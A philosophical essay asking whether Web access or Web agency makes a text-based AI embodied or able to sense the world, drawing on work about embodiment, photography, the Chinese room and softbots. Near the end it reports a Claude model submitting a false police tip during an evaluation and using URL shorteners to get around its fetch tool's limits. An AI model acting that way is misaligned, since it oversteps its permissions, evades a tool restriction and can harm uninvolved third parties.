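A stricter view is that certain kinds of thinking need a body shaped like an organism's. Ziemke's simplest example is a small wheeled robot that researchers built to model how crickets move toward sounds. They set its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, and this spacing did part of the work of picking out certain frequencies, so the robot needed less processing. Newen and Gallagher (2026), in *4E Cognition*, give a similar example from living animals. Human eyes face forward and share a field of about 135 degrees, which helps us judge depth. A horse's eyes are on the sides of its head and share only 65 to 80 degrees, so it sees nearly all its surroundings but judges depth less well over most of them.

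Newen and Gallagher call a mental process *strongly* embodied if features of the body outside the brain, such as posture or the position of the eyes, are part of the process itself. A *weakly* embodied process needs only the brain activity typical of sensing and moving. For example, people who hear the word "kick" show activity in the brain area that represents the foot. A text-only model has no body and has never had to control one, so it is not embodied in either sense, even with Web access.

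The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1996 that a neural network without a body would be at a serious disadvantage in learning to cope with the human world, because it has no up or down, front or back, inside or outside. He thought such networks would need humanlike robot bodies. French made a similar point with his remark about a being with eyes on its knees. Ziemke accepted that arms and legs might be essential to humanlike thinking but complained that this view does not explain why. Someone has to identify which feature of the body matters for a given question, as the cricket researchers did with the distance between the ears.

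### Living bodies

The strictest view in Ziemke's list requires a living body. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll compared a watch, which a watchmaker assembles from finished parts, with a newt, which grows from a single cell that produces its own organs. Maturana and Varela called a system *autopoietic*, or self-producing, if its processes keep making the components that carry them out. A cell does this, but a car or a robot does not, because a factory makes its parts. For Maturana and Varela, thinking in the broadest sense is what living things do in dealing with their environment. Varela later founded the *enactive* approach, which ties the mind closely to a living creature's activity.

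In *Are Robots Embodied?* (2001), Ziemke argued that robots of the time could not be embodied in the way living organisms are, even if they could learn or a computer had evolved their body plans. In the work he described, people still built the evolved bodies from parts, and the finished bodies could not reorganize themselves. A robot also has no needs of its own. An organism that fails to regulate itself dies, but a robot fails only by a standard that its designer or an observer has set. Ziemke did not rule out this kind of embodiment for future machines made of self-repairing materials.

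If this definition is right, the body claim is false, and so is the ordinary assumption that a robot has what Turney's computer lacked. A single bacterium would also qualify. Ziemke saw this as a weakness for anyone who wants to know what is special about human thinking, because equating life with cognition to some degree avoids the question. Ma and Narayanan object that survival is one long and difficult goal among others, which a digital agent could match with a complex enough goal in a complex enough environment. Defenders of the living-body view would answer that somebody else would have set the agent's goal.

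The remaining item on Ziemke's list, social embodiment, concerns the role of posture, gesture and facial expression in social interaction. Someone who sees another person slump may slump too, and feel worse as a result. Ziemke left open whether social embodiment requires a living body. Text-based systems have no posture of their own, although they can describe a slump.

### Recent definitions

Recent writers on AI agents still disagree about whether looking like a body is enough. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) defines an agent as embodied if it has a visual, virtual or physical form, so an animated character on a screen qualifies but an agent that exists only on the Web without a visual form does not. This is an odd reason to exclude Web agents, because giving one a cartoon face would make it embodied without changing anything it can detect or do. The definition makes more sense given that one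 of its purposes was to improve how people interact with machines, since people respond to faces.

*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) rejects this approach with the line "Embodiment follows causal constitution rather than appearance." An avatar that only speaks a program's output is an interface, but a virtual body counts if its position, energy or shape limits what the agent can do and carries the consequences forward. The paper concludes that Hermes Agent, a program that stores notes about its user and feeds them into later conversations, has no body. The notes change what it writes later, but they do not constrain what it perceives or does.

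*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact criterion. An agent has sensors, a policy (the rule that turns what it observes into actions) and actuators, and it is embodied when these are part of the environment's state, so that events there can change how it senses, decides or acts. Living things are the most embodied, because the world can injure or reshape any part of them. Simulated agents formally qualify, since events in the simulation update their policy. A simulated agent that needed some resource to keep its eyesight sharp would be more embodied. The paper adds *mortality* as another condition, meaning that the agent can reach states it cannot recover from.

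This criterion gives an unexpected result for Turney's program, because its only sensor, AltaVista, was itself part of the Web. A change to the search engine's index or to its NEAR command changed what the program could detect. The Web could not affect the rest of the program, which ran on Turney's computer. A Web agent is more exposed, since the text of a page can alter what it does next and a site can take away some of its actions by blocking its account. But its code and network weights normally sit on machines that ordinary pages cannot touch, whereas a robot can scratch its camera or break an arm.

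Engineers who build robots today tend to stay close to Brooks's view. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes embodied intelligence as a closed loop of perception, thinking and action in the physical world, where a machine learns by exploring and handling things rather than by passively taking in data. By this description, reading the Web is passive learning, however much a machine reads.

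### Applying the definitions

| What embodiment requires | Text-only model, no connection | Program that queries the Web | Web agent | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual influence with an environment | Yes, with its user | Yes, with the Web | Yes, with the Web | Yes |
| Competence gained in that environment | Doubtful, as training is one-way | No, if hand-written | Only if it learned by acting there | Only if it learned by acting there |
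| Being a physical object | Hardware only | Hardware only | Hardware only | Yes |
| Spatial presence in the physical world | No | No | No | Yes |
| Sensors and actuators in the physical world | No | No | No | Yes |
| An organism-like body | No | No | No | If built that way |
| A living body | No | No | No | No |
| Posture and expression in social life | No | No | No | Open |
| A visual, virtual or physical form | No | No | Only with an avatar | Yes |
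| Own parts exposed to the environment | Barely | Its sensor only | Partly | Yes |

Comparing the unconnected model with the program that queries the Web shows that the connection makes little difference to embodiment. Under the mutual-influence criterion, it changes the system's environment but not the verdict. Under Christov-Moore and colleagues' criterion, it exposes one part of the program. Under the other criteria, going online brings a text-based system no closer to having a body. Its one clear gain is a relation with the Web, of the kind that the outcrop has with the wind. A Web agent does somewhat better because it can act, so its case needs separate treatment.

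### Choosing a definition for a purpose

None of this shows that the broad definitions are mistakes. Quick and colleagues wanted roboticists and software researchers to exchange ideas, and they worried that requiring physical bodies would exclude attempts to produce lifelike behavior in software. A definition that covers both bacteria and programs is useful for that purpose, and it matters little that it also covers the outcrop. Christov-Moore and colleagues want to explain why organisms look after themselves and each other, so they need a definition in which the world can hurt an agent. A robot builder can reasonably ignore both definitions.

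An argument about embodiment can fail when readers apply a definition from another paper. Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence doesn't require embodiment, and they acknowledge that other readings of their terms could lead to other conclusions. Under Quick and colleagues' definition, the Web-browsing agent that Ma and Narayanan imagine would be embodied, so it would no longer show that intelligence can do without a body. The two papers do not really disagree about what such an agent could do.

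French's prediction about disembodied computers is empty if embodiment is mutual influence. If embodiment requires a living body, every existing computer is disembodied, and the prediction is simply that all of them will fail his test. That version is easy to test, but French can't have meant that, because a living body isn't enough to pass the test. A cat, for example, has a living body but can't say whether "Flugly" suits a film actress.

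French and Labiouse's standard, a body like ours and a human's experience of the world, combines two of Ziemke's notions of embodiment, the organism-like and the historical. Web access supplies neither, so Turney was right to call his computer disembodied in the sense relevant to his debate.

His colleagues had still noticed something real, though "embodied" is not the best word for it. Newen and Gallagher call a mental ability *embedded* if it depends causally on something in the environment and *extended* if that thing is part of the ability itself. The standard example of an extended ability, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who keeps the address of a museum in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook is part of Otto's memory because it is reliably available and easy to consult, and he trusts it more or less automatically.

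Turney's program used AltaVista in much this way. It queried the search engine for every rating, used the counts without checking them, and could rate nothing without them. A formula probably has no mind to extend, but most of the program's ability to rate smells certainly lay outside the computer. The Web gave the program information without giving it a body, much as Otto's notebook gives him an address without giving him another body.

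## Is reading the Web a way of sensing the world?

A system can get information from the Web without a body, but getting information might itself be a kind of sensing. Turney's colleagues could still object that, although his computer had no body, the Web did for it what eyes and a nose do for us.

### What makes something a sense

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes three parts of the ordinary idea of a sense. Senses bring in *input* from the outside world. They involve a rich kind of *experience*, such as the way red looks. And they represent things in an *analog* or picture-like way, rather than in arbitrary symbols. Seeing an apple involves all three, but each can be missing. Someone who pictures an apple with closed eyes gets no input from it, people can perceive things without being conscious of them, and a digital sensor need not produce analog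 representations.

Text easily counts as input. Turney's program received page counts, and a language model receives whatever a user types. Text fits the other two strands less well. A sentence is not picture-like, Turney's formula surely experienced nothing, and nobody knows whether language models experience anything. Chalmers therefore concludes that text input is a sense on some definitions and not on others.

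His own working definition requires only one of the three, so text qualifies. But he was arguing against the view that thinking requires senses, and he chose a broad definition to be fair to the people who hold that view. The definition is less useful to Turney's colleagues, because if any input counts as sensing, a pocket calculator senses the world through its keys.

"Input from the outside world" is also ambiguous, because it can mean the text a computer receives or the things that text describes. If a connected computer reads that fresh bread smells wonderful, nobody disputes that it has detected those words. The claim that it senses the world requires it to detect the bread. Chalmers grants that even an imagined being that can only think and talk can at least know that it received the sentence "I am conscious" when someone says it.

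### What photographs can teach about text

Philosophers have had a similar argument about photographs. In 1984 Kendall Walton claimed that when we look at a photograph of a dead relative we literally see the relative, which we don't when we look at a painting. Cohen and Meskin disagree with him, but explain his reasoning in *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs*. If the relative had been smiling, the photograph would have looked different, whatever the photographer believed. A realistic painting might have looked different too, but only because the painter noticed the smile and chose to paint it.

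Cohen and Meskin use the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information to make the first of these points exact. A working thermometer carries information about the temperature of its room because

P(room is 72°F | thermometer reads 72°F) is much higher than P(room is 72°F | thermometer does not read 72°F)

and because the reading would change if the room got warmer. If another room down the hall also happens to be at 72°F, the thermometer carries no information about it. That room could cool down without any change in the reading.

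Walton had one more test that applies directly to text. He imagined a machine that detects light and prints a description of the scene in front of it. No person's beliefs affect the printout, yet he thought that reading it would obviously not be seeing the scene. *AI can't let me see Karl Marx* (2022) explains that he attributed this to the kinds of mistakes people make. A reader can easily confuse a house with a horse or a hearse because the words look alike, while someone looking at a house, or at a photograph of one, is more likely to mistake it for a barn.

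Turney's program made the kind of mistake a reader makes when its search for names like "Flugly" found the word "Fluid". Language models use context, so they should make fewer such mistakes, but systems that take in text still make them. In 2022 the image generator Midjourney reliably drew the philosopher when a user typed "Karl Marx", but produced a street scene and a jar of ointment when the user typed "Karl Marks".

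Hopkins, in *Factive Pictorial Experience*, describes a common contrast between paintings and photographs, that a painting gives us knowledge roughly as a reliable informant's testimony does, while a photograph gives it more as perception does. This is one reason courts accept photographs as evidence. Moon, in *Some Photographic Images Are Transparent*, adds the condition that literal seeing happens at the same time as what is seen. It also seems important that someone using a sense can usually choose what to sample, for instance by turning their head.

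### Three ways to learn that it is raining

Suppose a program has to find out whether it is raining in Ottawa and can read three texts. The first is an online feed from a rain gauge, which adds a new figure every five minutes, most recently 0.4 mm. The second is a new post by a resident who got soaked on her way to work. The third is an old novel in which rain falls on Parliament Hill. It is raining, so the program will get the right answer from any of them.

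| | Gauge's feed | Resident's post | Old novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the text be different on a dry day? | Yes | Probably | No |
| Is it current? | Within minutes | If she wrote it today | No |
| Does somebody's judgment come in between? | Only in setting up the gauge | Yes | Yes |
| Can the program choose what to sample? | When to check, but not where the gauge stands | It can look for other posts or ask her | Only which page to read |

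If a novel describes rain in a city and it happens to be raining there today, the match is a coincidence, just as a thermometer in one room can happen to match the temperature of another. The novel still carries information about the effects of rain, because a novelist who knew the city would have written differently if rain didn't soak coats and empty the streets. Most of a language model's training text is similarly almost useless for finding out whether it is raining now, but quite good for finding out what rain does.

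The post depends on the weather only through the resident, who may be joking or may have mistaken a lawn sprinkler for rain. A lack of posts is also hard to interpret, because people rarely post that it isn't raining, whereas the gauge sends zeros throughout a dry day.

The gauge does best, and its output is text, like the novel. So knowing that a system takes in only text doesn't tell us whether it can sense anything. It would still be odd to say that the program *sees* the rain, because a misplaced decimal point would make it mistake a drizzle for a downpour, and nobody standing outside would make that mistake. In *Looking Again through Photographs*, Walton reports a similar point from his critic Edwin Martin, that seismograph traces and footprints are produced as mechanically as photographs, but we don't see earthquakes or feet through them.

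Sensing can be much simpler than seeing, and engineers call a rain gauge a sensor. A program that reads the gauge's feed on the Web has a rain sensor in the same way that a thermostat has a temperature sensor. The Web only carries the readings from the gauge to the program, and a cable would do that just as well.

### Whether understanding a sentence is perceiving

The philosopher Ruth Millikan would treat the resident's post more like the gauge. In *Direct Perception Through Language* she argues that understanding language is another form of sensory perception. On her account, if one thing is a sign of a second, and the second is a sign of a third, then the first is a sign of the third. Her example is rain, which sounds different on a roof, on earth, on snow and on water, and different again when it reaches us as the sentence "It's raining!" She thinks we can perceive rain through any of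 these sounds.

Millikan's view is the best philosophical support for the sensing claim. If she is right, a program that understands the resident's post, rather than just matching its words, perceives the rain in Ottawa.

*Hearing it rain* accepts much of her account of how people learn language but argues that she undermines it by equating understanding with perception. *Why Verbal Understanding is Unlikely to be an Extended Form of Perception* contrasts her view with the tradition of Paul Grice, in which a listener has to work out what the speaker intends. Grice's tradition fits the Web better. Anyone who relies on the resident's post has to consider whether she is serious, whereas someone who hears rain on a roof has no speaker to interpret.

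Even if Millikan is right, her argument covers only some of the Web. It requires each sign in the chain to depend on the one before it, and no such chain connects today's rain to the text of the novel.

### Searle's robot

Some philosophers would say that these comparisons credit machines with too much, because even a camera would not give a computer understanding. The argument comes from *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, in which Searle (1980) imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing, which he can't read, and English rules for answering some strings of characters with others. He follows the rules so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

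Searle's critics, whom he identified as people at Yale, proposed in the *robot reply* to put the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answered that they had conceded that thinking involves more than handling symbols. He also thought that the robot didn't help. If he were inside it, with some of the Chinese symbols coming from the camera and others driving the motors, he would have more symbols to handle, but he wouldn't know where they came from or see what the camera was pointing at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a version in which the camera's output arrives as binary digits on a ticker tape in the corner of the room, and means just as little to him.

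The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that Searle had shown only that a man sitting in the robot's head is the wrong kind of link between the robot and the world. It doesn't follow that no link would work. Fodor admitted that nobody knew what the right link was.

Harnad (1989), in *Minds, Machines and Searle*, accepted Searle's argument against systems that only manipulate symbols but held that it fails against systems that also have *transducers*, such as cameras and microphones, which turn light or sound into signals. Searle can do the work of a program by following its rules, but to do the work of a camera he would have to look at the scene, and then he would be seeing it. Searle (1993), in *The Failures of Computationalism*, called the appeal to transducers ad hoc and thought that nobody who knew anything about the brain would expect transducers plus computation to match its powers. Harnad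 replied that a large part of the nervous system does exactly this kind of transduction.

Harnad has the stronger argument in this exchange, at least on sensing. Searle's argument is about understanding, and a system might sense a thing without understanding it, as a thermostat presumably does. Harnad's point also helps to sort the three Ottawa texts. The gauge's feed comes from a transducer that turns falling water into a signal, while the post comes from a resident whose own eyes and skin are the transducers.

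### If a camera counts, why not text?

Searle's answer treats camera data and text alike, since he thinks neither gives a computer any understanding. It doesn't help someone who believes that a robot with a camera senses its surroundings but that Turney's computer did not. That person has to explain the difference, because camera images and sentences both reach a program as strings of numbers.

Chalmers makes much the same comparison for multimodal models. Image files do provide input, but they are normally digital too, and a text-only model already had input. The numbers a computer processes mean nothing in themselves, but that doesn't rule out sensing. People sense the world with brains that, according to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, work by changing concentrations of chemicals that also have no meaning on their own.

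One good reply is that Walton's test still separates images from descriptions after a computer has digitized both. In an image file, nearby numbers usually stand for nearby points in the scene, and a slightly higher number means a slightly brighter point. A small error therefore produces a slightly different picture, whereas one wrong letter in a description can change "house" to "horse".

But this does not separate images from text. The gauge's figures also preserve order, since 0.5 mm is a little more rain than 0.4 mm. Anyone can write out a photograph as a list of brightness values and paste it into a text box. The reply's distinction is between measurements and descriptions in words, and a text-based system can receive both.

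Cohen and Meskin's objection to Walton suggests another reply. They hold that a process lets us see an object only if it carries information about where the object is in relation to us. Mirrors do this, but photographs don't. When someone carries a picture of their grandmother across the room, her direction from them changes but the picture doesn't. A robot's camera passes this test because its image shifts when the robot turns, but a Web page fails because its text is the same wherever the computer is.

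Walton objected that we can see a carnation through a long series of mirrors without any idea where it is. Cohen and Meskin answered that the process only has to be of a kind that usually carries information about where the object is. Moon rejects their requirement altogether. Even if it is correct, it applies only to seeing objects, and people can smell gas without knowing where it is coming from. The requirement would show that reading the Web is not a way of seeing, but it might still be some other way of sensing.

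The strongest reply is that people chose to write nearly every sentence on the Web, whereas nobody chooses the value of each point in a camera image. This objection doesn't apply to the gauge's figures, which nobody chooses either, but it does apply to most of the text Turney's program relied on. When AltaVista found "nice" near "ocean" on 270 pages, the ocean had influenced that number only through people who had smelled it, or heard about it, and then chose to write something.

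The program did pass the tests in one respect. The counts would have been different if people had written differently about the ocean, and nobody at AltaVista made them up. The program detected how people wrote about the ocean, not the ocean itself.

### People as the sensors

Turney's own comparison of Web queries to a survey is consistent with this view. A pollster who asks a thousand people how nice fresh bread smells gets a reliable answer. She would get the same answer if she had lost her sense of smell, because she is measuring the reactions of people who have smelled the bread.

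Unlike someone searching the Web, a pollster picks her sample, asks everyone the same question and knows how many people refused to answer. Turney's sample consisted of people who had chosen to write about bread.

Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of people as sensors in *Generative Emergent Communication*. They ask how language models can contain so much knowledge of the physical world without having perceived any of it. They distinguish two kinds of *world model*. A person or animal builds the personal kind from its own perceptions and actions, to predict what will happen next. The general kind is a body of knowledge about things and how they relate, which need not come from any one individual's experience. They propose that language combines countless personal models into something resembling the general kind.

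In their notation, person *k* has a series of observations *x* and actions *a*, and forms an inner state *z* from them. A sentence *m* is then a sample from a probability distribution that depends on everybody's experiences:

m ~ q(m | all observations x and actions a of all people k)

A language model never receives the *x* or the *a*. It learns to predict *m*, and in doing so it forms inner states of its own:

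people's inner states → m → the language model's inner states

Taniguchi and colleagues compare society to an encoder that compresses experience into language, and the language model to a decoder. They think the model recovers relations between concepts, such as London being to the UK as Paris is to France, rather than anyone's particular experience. This would explain why models trained on text and models trained on images seem to develop similar internal structures, since the people who wrote the text saw the same world that the cameras photographed.

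Taniguchi and colleagues acknowledge that direct evidence for the hypothesis is still limited. They also claim too much when they write that the structure of the model's inner states *necessarily* mirrors the structure of people's. Different inner structures could predict the same sentences equally well, so experiments would have to show whether a given model has the human one. Much of what people write, including advertisements, lies and copied text, is also a poor sample of their experience.

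A language model also differs from the agents in their theory because it gets only messages. Each of those agents also builds a world model from its own observations, and uses messages to improve it. For example, an agent that can see behind a wall can tell the others what is there.

So the theory supports the substitute claim more than the sensing claim. In a related commentary, *Beyond Individuals*, Taniguchi (2025) treats language as a representation that people build together outside their heads, and extends the ideas of memory and attention from individuals to groups. Memory seems the better comparison for a model's training text, which records what other people sensed before the model was trained.

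### What people leave out

If people are the sensors, it matters what they write down. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, define *reporting bias* as the difference between how often things happen and how often people write about them. They measured it using Google's counts of phrases in about a trillion words of Web text from around 2006.

| Phrase | Count | Phrase | Count |
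|---|---|---|---|
| "murdered" | 2,843,529 | "breathed" | 725,034 |
| "was late" | 368,922 | "was on time" | 23,997 |
| "won the race" | 66,011 | "lost the race" | 10,430 |
| "his/her/my/your head" | 18,907,427 | the same with "spleen" | 47,216 |

Someone who took these counts at face value would think that murder is about four times as common as breathing, and that only one person in 400 has a spleen. Plane crashes came up 603,933 times and car crashes 1,748,832 times. In the United States in 2006 there were 83 plane crashes and more than 4.3 million car crashes, which works out at about 7,300 mentions for each plane crash and 0.4 for each car crash. (The comparison is rough, because the Web text also covers other years and countries.)

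Gordon and Van Durme give two main reasons why how often text mentions something differs from how often it occurs in the world. People leave out what their readers already know, so they mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow, and that a man has one leg but not that he has two. They also write about what interests them. As a result, Cyc, a large hand-built database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone it had on record from that time was.

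A thermometer that reads two degrees high is still an instrument, and anyone who knows about the error can subtract two. Reporting bias is harder to correct because it differs from topic to topic. It also affects exactly the knowledge French cared about. Gordon and Van Durme suspect that people hardly ever state some basic facts, such as that solid objects keep their shape or that nobody can grab something out of reach, because they are born with this knowledge or learn it by handling things before they can talk.

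But a fact that nobody states can still show in how people write. Someone who writes "both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" makes sense only if dropped glasses usually break, and "the tree had no branches" is worth writing only because most trees have them. Gordon and Van Durme recommended collecting sentences like these. Turney's page-counting method could not use them. Training can push a language model to learn the underlying fact, because it helps predict what comes after the "but".

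### Old text and machine-written text

The most frequent claim on the Web may also be out of date. Gordon and Van Durme gave the example that in 2013 the Web contained an enormous number of statements that George Bush was president of the United States. A language model's training text stops at some date, so an offline model cannot detect anything that happened later. By Moon's condition, nothing it does with that text is like seeing. A model that can search the Web can get current information, but only about things that people or instruments have recently put online.

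A growing share of Web text comes from language models, which weakens the idea of people as sensors. If a program wrote the post about getting soaked in Ottawa, the event may not have happened, and the post would have been the same on a dry day. In Taniguchi and colleagues' terms, the chain gets longer, running from people's experience to their text, to a model, to the model's text, and then to another model. Each step can lose information about the original experience, and none can add any unless something new comes in from outside.

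A program's post about rain is sometimes based on contact with the rain. If the program was connected to a rain gauge, its post may be more reliable than a resident's. A person who asks a model to describe a wet street, and corrects the description before posting it, has also added something from their own experience. What matters is whether a person or an instrument was in contact with the rain at some point before the text appeared, and a reader usually can't tell that from the text.

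## Does acting on the Web change the answer?

A program that only reads the Web doesn't change the pages it reads. People, by contrast, act on things and then perceive the result. Someone who can't tell whether a melon is ripe presses it, and what they feel depends partly on how they press. Many accounts of embodiment require a loop like this, and Turney's computer barely had one. A Web agent has one because it can click, post and buy things and then read what comes back. Turney's colleagues could therefore be right about a computer that acts on the Web even if they are wrong about one that only reads it.

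### Robots and softbots

Researchers were already arguing about this in the early 1990s. Brooks wanted them to build mobile robots because he thought intelligence came from interaction with the world. His robot Herbert wandered around the laboratory collecting soda cans. It stored nothing for longer than three seconds, and its behavior modules did not send one another messages. A laser scanner helped the wheels line the robot up with a can. The arm's controllers monitored the wheels and began to reach when the wheels stopped. The fingers closed when something broke an infrared beam between them, so a person could also hand Herbert a can. Herbert coordinated its actions through its own movements and the objects around it, where an ordinary program would use messages and a stored map.

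Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replied that researchers could study complete agents in real environments without building robots. He proposed using operating systems and databases instead. In these systems, unlike in a simulation where a programmer decides what happens, other people log in, rename files and disconnect machines whether or not the agent is ready. Software is also cheaper than robots. Etzioni complained that robots drew researchers into the mechanics of seeing and moving and away from central problems such as planning. Brooks would probably have disagreed, since he thought those mechanics were a large part of intelligence.

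Etzioni's group at the University of Washington built agents for these environments and called them softbots, short for software robots. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, described one whose "sensors" included the search services archie, gopher and netfind. Its "effectors", the counterpart of hands, included e-mail, ftp (which copies files between computers) and telnet (which logs in to a remote computer). The softbot could use netfind to find a researcher's e-mail address, but netfind required the name of his institution. The softbot would therefore look for one of his technical reports in a bibliographic database, get the name from it, and then use netfind.

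Etzioni, Lesh and Segal's group named its UNIX softbot Rodney, which is also Brooks's first name. In *Building Softbots for UNIX*, they contrast a softbot, which works toward explicit goals that a person gives it, with a "Brooksian Creature", which in their view only follows pre-programmed instincts.

Giving a program effectors as well as sensors creates a problem that a read-only program doesn't have. Suppose a user asks Rodney to find the file called "core-dump". Rodney could satisfy the request by renaming some other file, such as a half-written paper. If the user then asked it to delete "core-dump", it would delete the paper. To prevent this, the designers described each command by what it causes and what it lets Rodney observe, and they marked some goals as things to find out without changing them. For instance, the command that counts the characters in a file reveals a number without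 changing anything. Animals constantly need a similar distinction, for example to tell whether the scene moved or their eyes did.

### Which programs act

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that a well-known textbook definition of an agent was too broad. It covered anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. If any input counts as perceiving and any output as acting, every program is an agent. They therefore added that an agent must act over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect what it will sense later. A payroll program doesn't qualify because its output doesn't normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and stops. A thermostat does, since it turns on the heating and then senses the warmer room.

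Turney's program was closer to the payroll program. Each query determined which count came back, but no query changed the pages that later counts depended on, and the program did nothing further once it had computed its ratings.

In *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, Franklin (1997) argued that software agents of this kind could be embodied. His version of structural coupling is stricter than the one that counts a granite outcrop as embodied. It requires the agent's design to fit its environment, so that it senses what is relevant to its needs and can act to meet them. One of his examples, Sumpy, was a program that moved between directories in a UNIX file system, compressed some files, backed up others, and put itself to sleep when the system was busy. Another, Virtual Mattie, was a clerical program that sensed only incoming e-mail and sent out seminar announcements.

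A rock has no needs, so it fails Franklin's test. It is less clear whose needs Sumpy was meeting. Franklin thought every agent gets its basic drives from evolution or a designer, and he accepted either source. If he is right, a browser on an office computer isn't embodied in the Web, but a program that looks after something there could be.

### A program modeled on a bacterium

Two years later, Quick and colleagues described Phenomorph, a program that treated Web pages much as *E. coli* treats the fluid around it. The user typed keywords, which took the place of nutrients. The program's core was a *cellular automaton*, a row of cells that each switch on or off according to simple rules. Pages containing the keywords stimulated this row. The more active the row was, the more likely Phenomorph was to "run", its version of swimming smoothly, rather than "tumble". It did both by following hyperlinks.

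Quick and colleagues wanted to see whether their definition of embodiment worked in software, not to build a good search engine. They planned to put the same program into a physical environment and an abstract mathematical one. They thought Kushmerick's earlier work on software agents showed that without a general definition, researchers could copy how physical creatures behave but not what produces the behavior.

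Phenomorph responded to pages in various unscripted ways, but it did not home in on pages about the keywords as a bacterium homes in on food. Quick and colleagues said they had not yet developed it far enough. The Web may also have made this harder. The concentration of nutrients in a fluid usually changes gradually, so a bacterium that is finding more food can do well by continuing in the same direction. A Web page has no link that continues in the same direction, and a page full of keywords can link to an advertisement. Phenomorph also moved between pages without changing anything on them.

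### The loop of a present-day Web agent

Present-day Web agents are far more capable, and they do change pages. Suppose a user asks one whether it is raining in Ottawa:

1. A control program, often called a *harness*, gives the language model the request and a list of possible actions, such as opening a page, clicking, typing and submitting a form.
2. The model writes an action as text, perhaps an instruction to search for recent posts from Ottawa.
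3. The harness carries out the action by sending a request to a Web server.
4. The server sends back a page. It may also change something of its own, such as adding a comment to a discussion.
5. The harness turns the page into text, shortens it if necessary, and adds it to a record of everything so far.
6. The model receives the whole record and writes the next action, and the cycle repeats until it writes a final answer.

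Some harnesses send a picture of the page instead, which makes the system multimodal rather than text-based. The network's weights normally don't change during a task. Anything the agent finds out is in the record, which later tasks can use only if the harness saves it.

The agent might find a post from this morning by a resident who got soaked on her way to work. It can reply and ask whether it is still raining, and she can look out of the window and answer. A program that only reads has to rely on what people happened to write, but this agent can prompt someone to make a new observation. It chose what to sample and got a current answer, but it still learned about the rain by testimony.

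A Web agent's actions can also affect people who never agreed to deal with it. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic had assigned it to make up example tasks on randomly chosen Web pages and carry them out. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

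This tip stayed in the website's records. If the site had forwarded it, a detective might have gone to somebody's door, but effects like that are only half of a loop. The model could have received the page the site returned after the form went in, but nothing that happened to the tip later could reach it during the task. Anthropic's staff found out what had happened, and the company says it is changing Claude's training. A forged letter can also do harm far from where it was written, and nobody thinks the letter has a body.

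Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action, and describes the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. Another kind is closer to what roboticists mean by a loop, because Claude acted on the Web to get more out of a tool that worked as one of its sensors. It used URL shortening services, which give a page a second, shorter address, to get around limits in its page-fetching tool.

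### The argument that the loop is enough

Ma and Narayanan argue that an intelligent agent needs a loop of this kind but doesn't need a body. They count an agent as intelligent if it has four abilities:

- *Prediction.* Language models already predict text well enough to pass the Turing test, which Ma and Narayanan think requires neither a body nor any link between words and things.
- *Motivation.* An agent has to rank some states as better than others. Symbols do not come ranked, so the ranking has to come from outside them, for instance from people who judge which of two answers is better.
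- *Understanding of causes.* An agent finds out what causes what by acting and observing what changes.
- *Learning from experience.* This takes a ranking and a way of reaching better states. Programs have learned chess and Go to a superhuman standard by trial and error, without bodies.

They then imagine a language model that works on the Internet, keeps its memory in files and writes its own tools. A cooperative human gives it the goal of earning a certain amount of money in a fixed time. The agent might sell code fixes or small programs, compare what each earns, and do more of whatever earns the most. The human follows the agent's instructions but contributes no ideas.

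However, the agent in this example relies on the human to transfer money, verify identity online and get past websites that block bots. Ma and Narayanan could answer that people also depend on one another without being less intelligent for it. Still, the example shows an agent that relies on a person's body when it needs one, which is a weaker result than an agent that never needs a body.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence needs grounding but not a body. Their argument that it doesn't need a body is the stronger one. They chose the four abilities because together they are enough for intelligence, so if an agent without a body could have all four, intelligence doesn't require a body. But even if most of the four abilities need grounding, there might be a way to be intelligent without the ones that do. Ma and Narayanan partly answer this objection by pointing out that prediction alone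 would not satisfy any of the five established definitions of intelligence they examined.

Neither part does much to answer French's questions. An agent that raises the price of its program and then sells fewer copies has learned something about buyers by trying it. But it could run a bakery's website for years and learn how bread smells only from what customers write. Ma and Narayanan accept that physical intuition may require a body in practice, but they don't think intelligence requires that intuition, which is what French's questions test.

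### Whether clicking is like moving your eyes

In 2001 the psychologist Kevin O'Regan and the philosopher Alva Noë proposed that seeing is a way of acting. On their *sensorimotor* theory, a person who sees has a practical grasp of how what they sense will change as they move. When you turn your eyes, everything in view shifts together. When you walk toward a loaf of bread, it takes up more of your view, and when you blink, it disappears. Closing your eyes doesn't make a sound stop, and O'Regan and Noë thought that differences like this are what make seeing different from hearing.

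A Web agent's actions also have regular effects on its input. Scrolling down brings up the next part of a page, going back usually returns to the previous page, and a link marked "Contact" generally leads to an address. An agent can rely on these rules most of the time, but people invented them and any website designer can break them, unlike the rule that objects look smaller from farther away.

More importantly, the rules are about pages. You can learn about a loaf's shape from how its appearance changes as you walk around it, but a page about bread scrolls just like a page about lawsuits. On the sensorimotor theory, an agent that has mastered the rules might count as perceiving pages, buttons and forms, but it would not count as perceiving what the pages describe.

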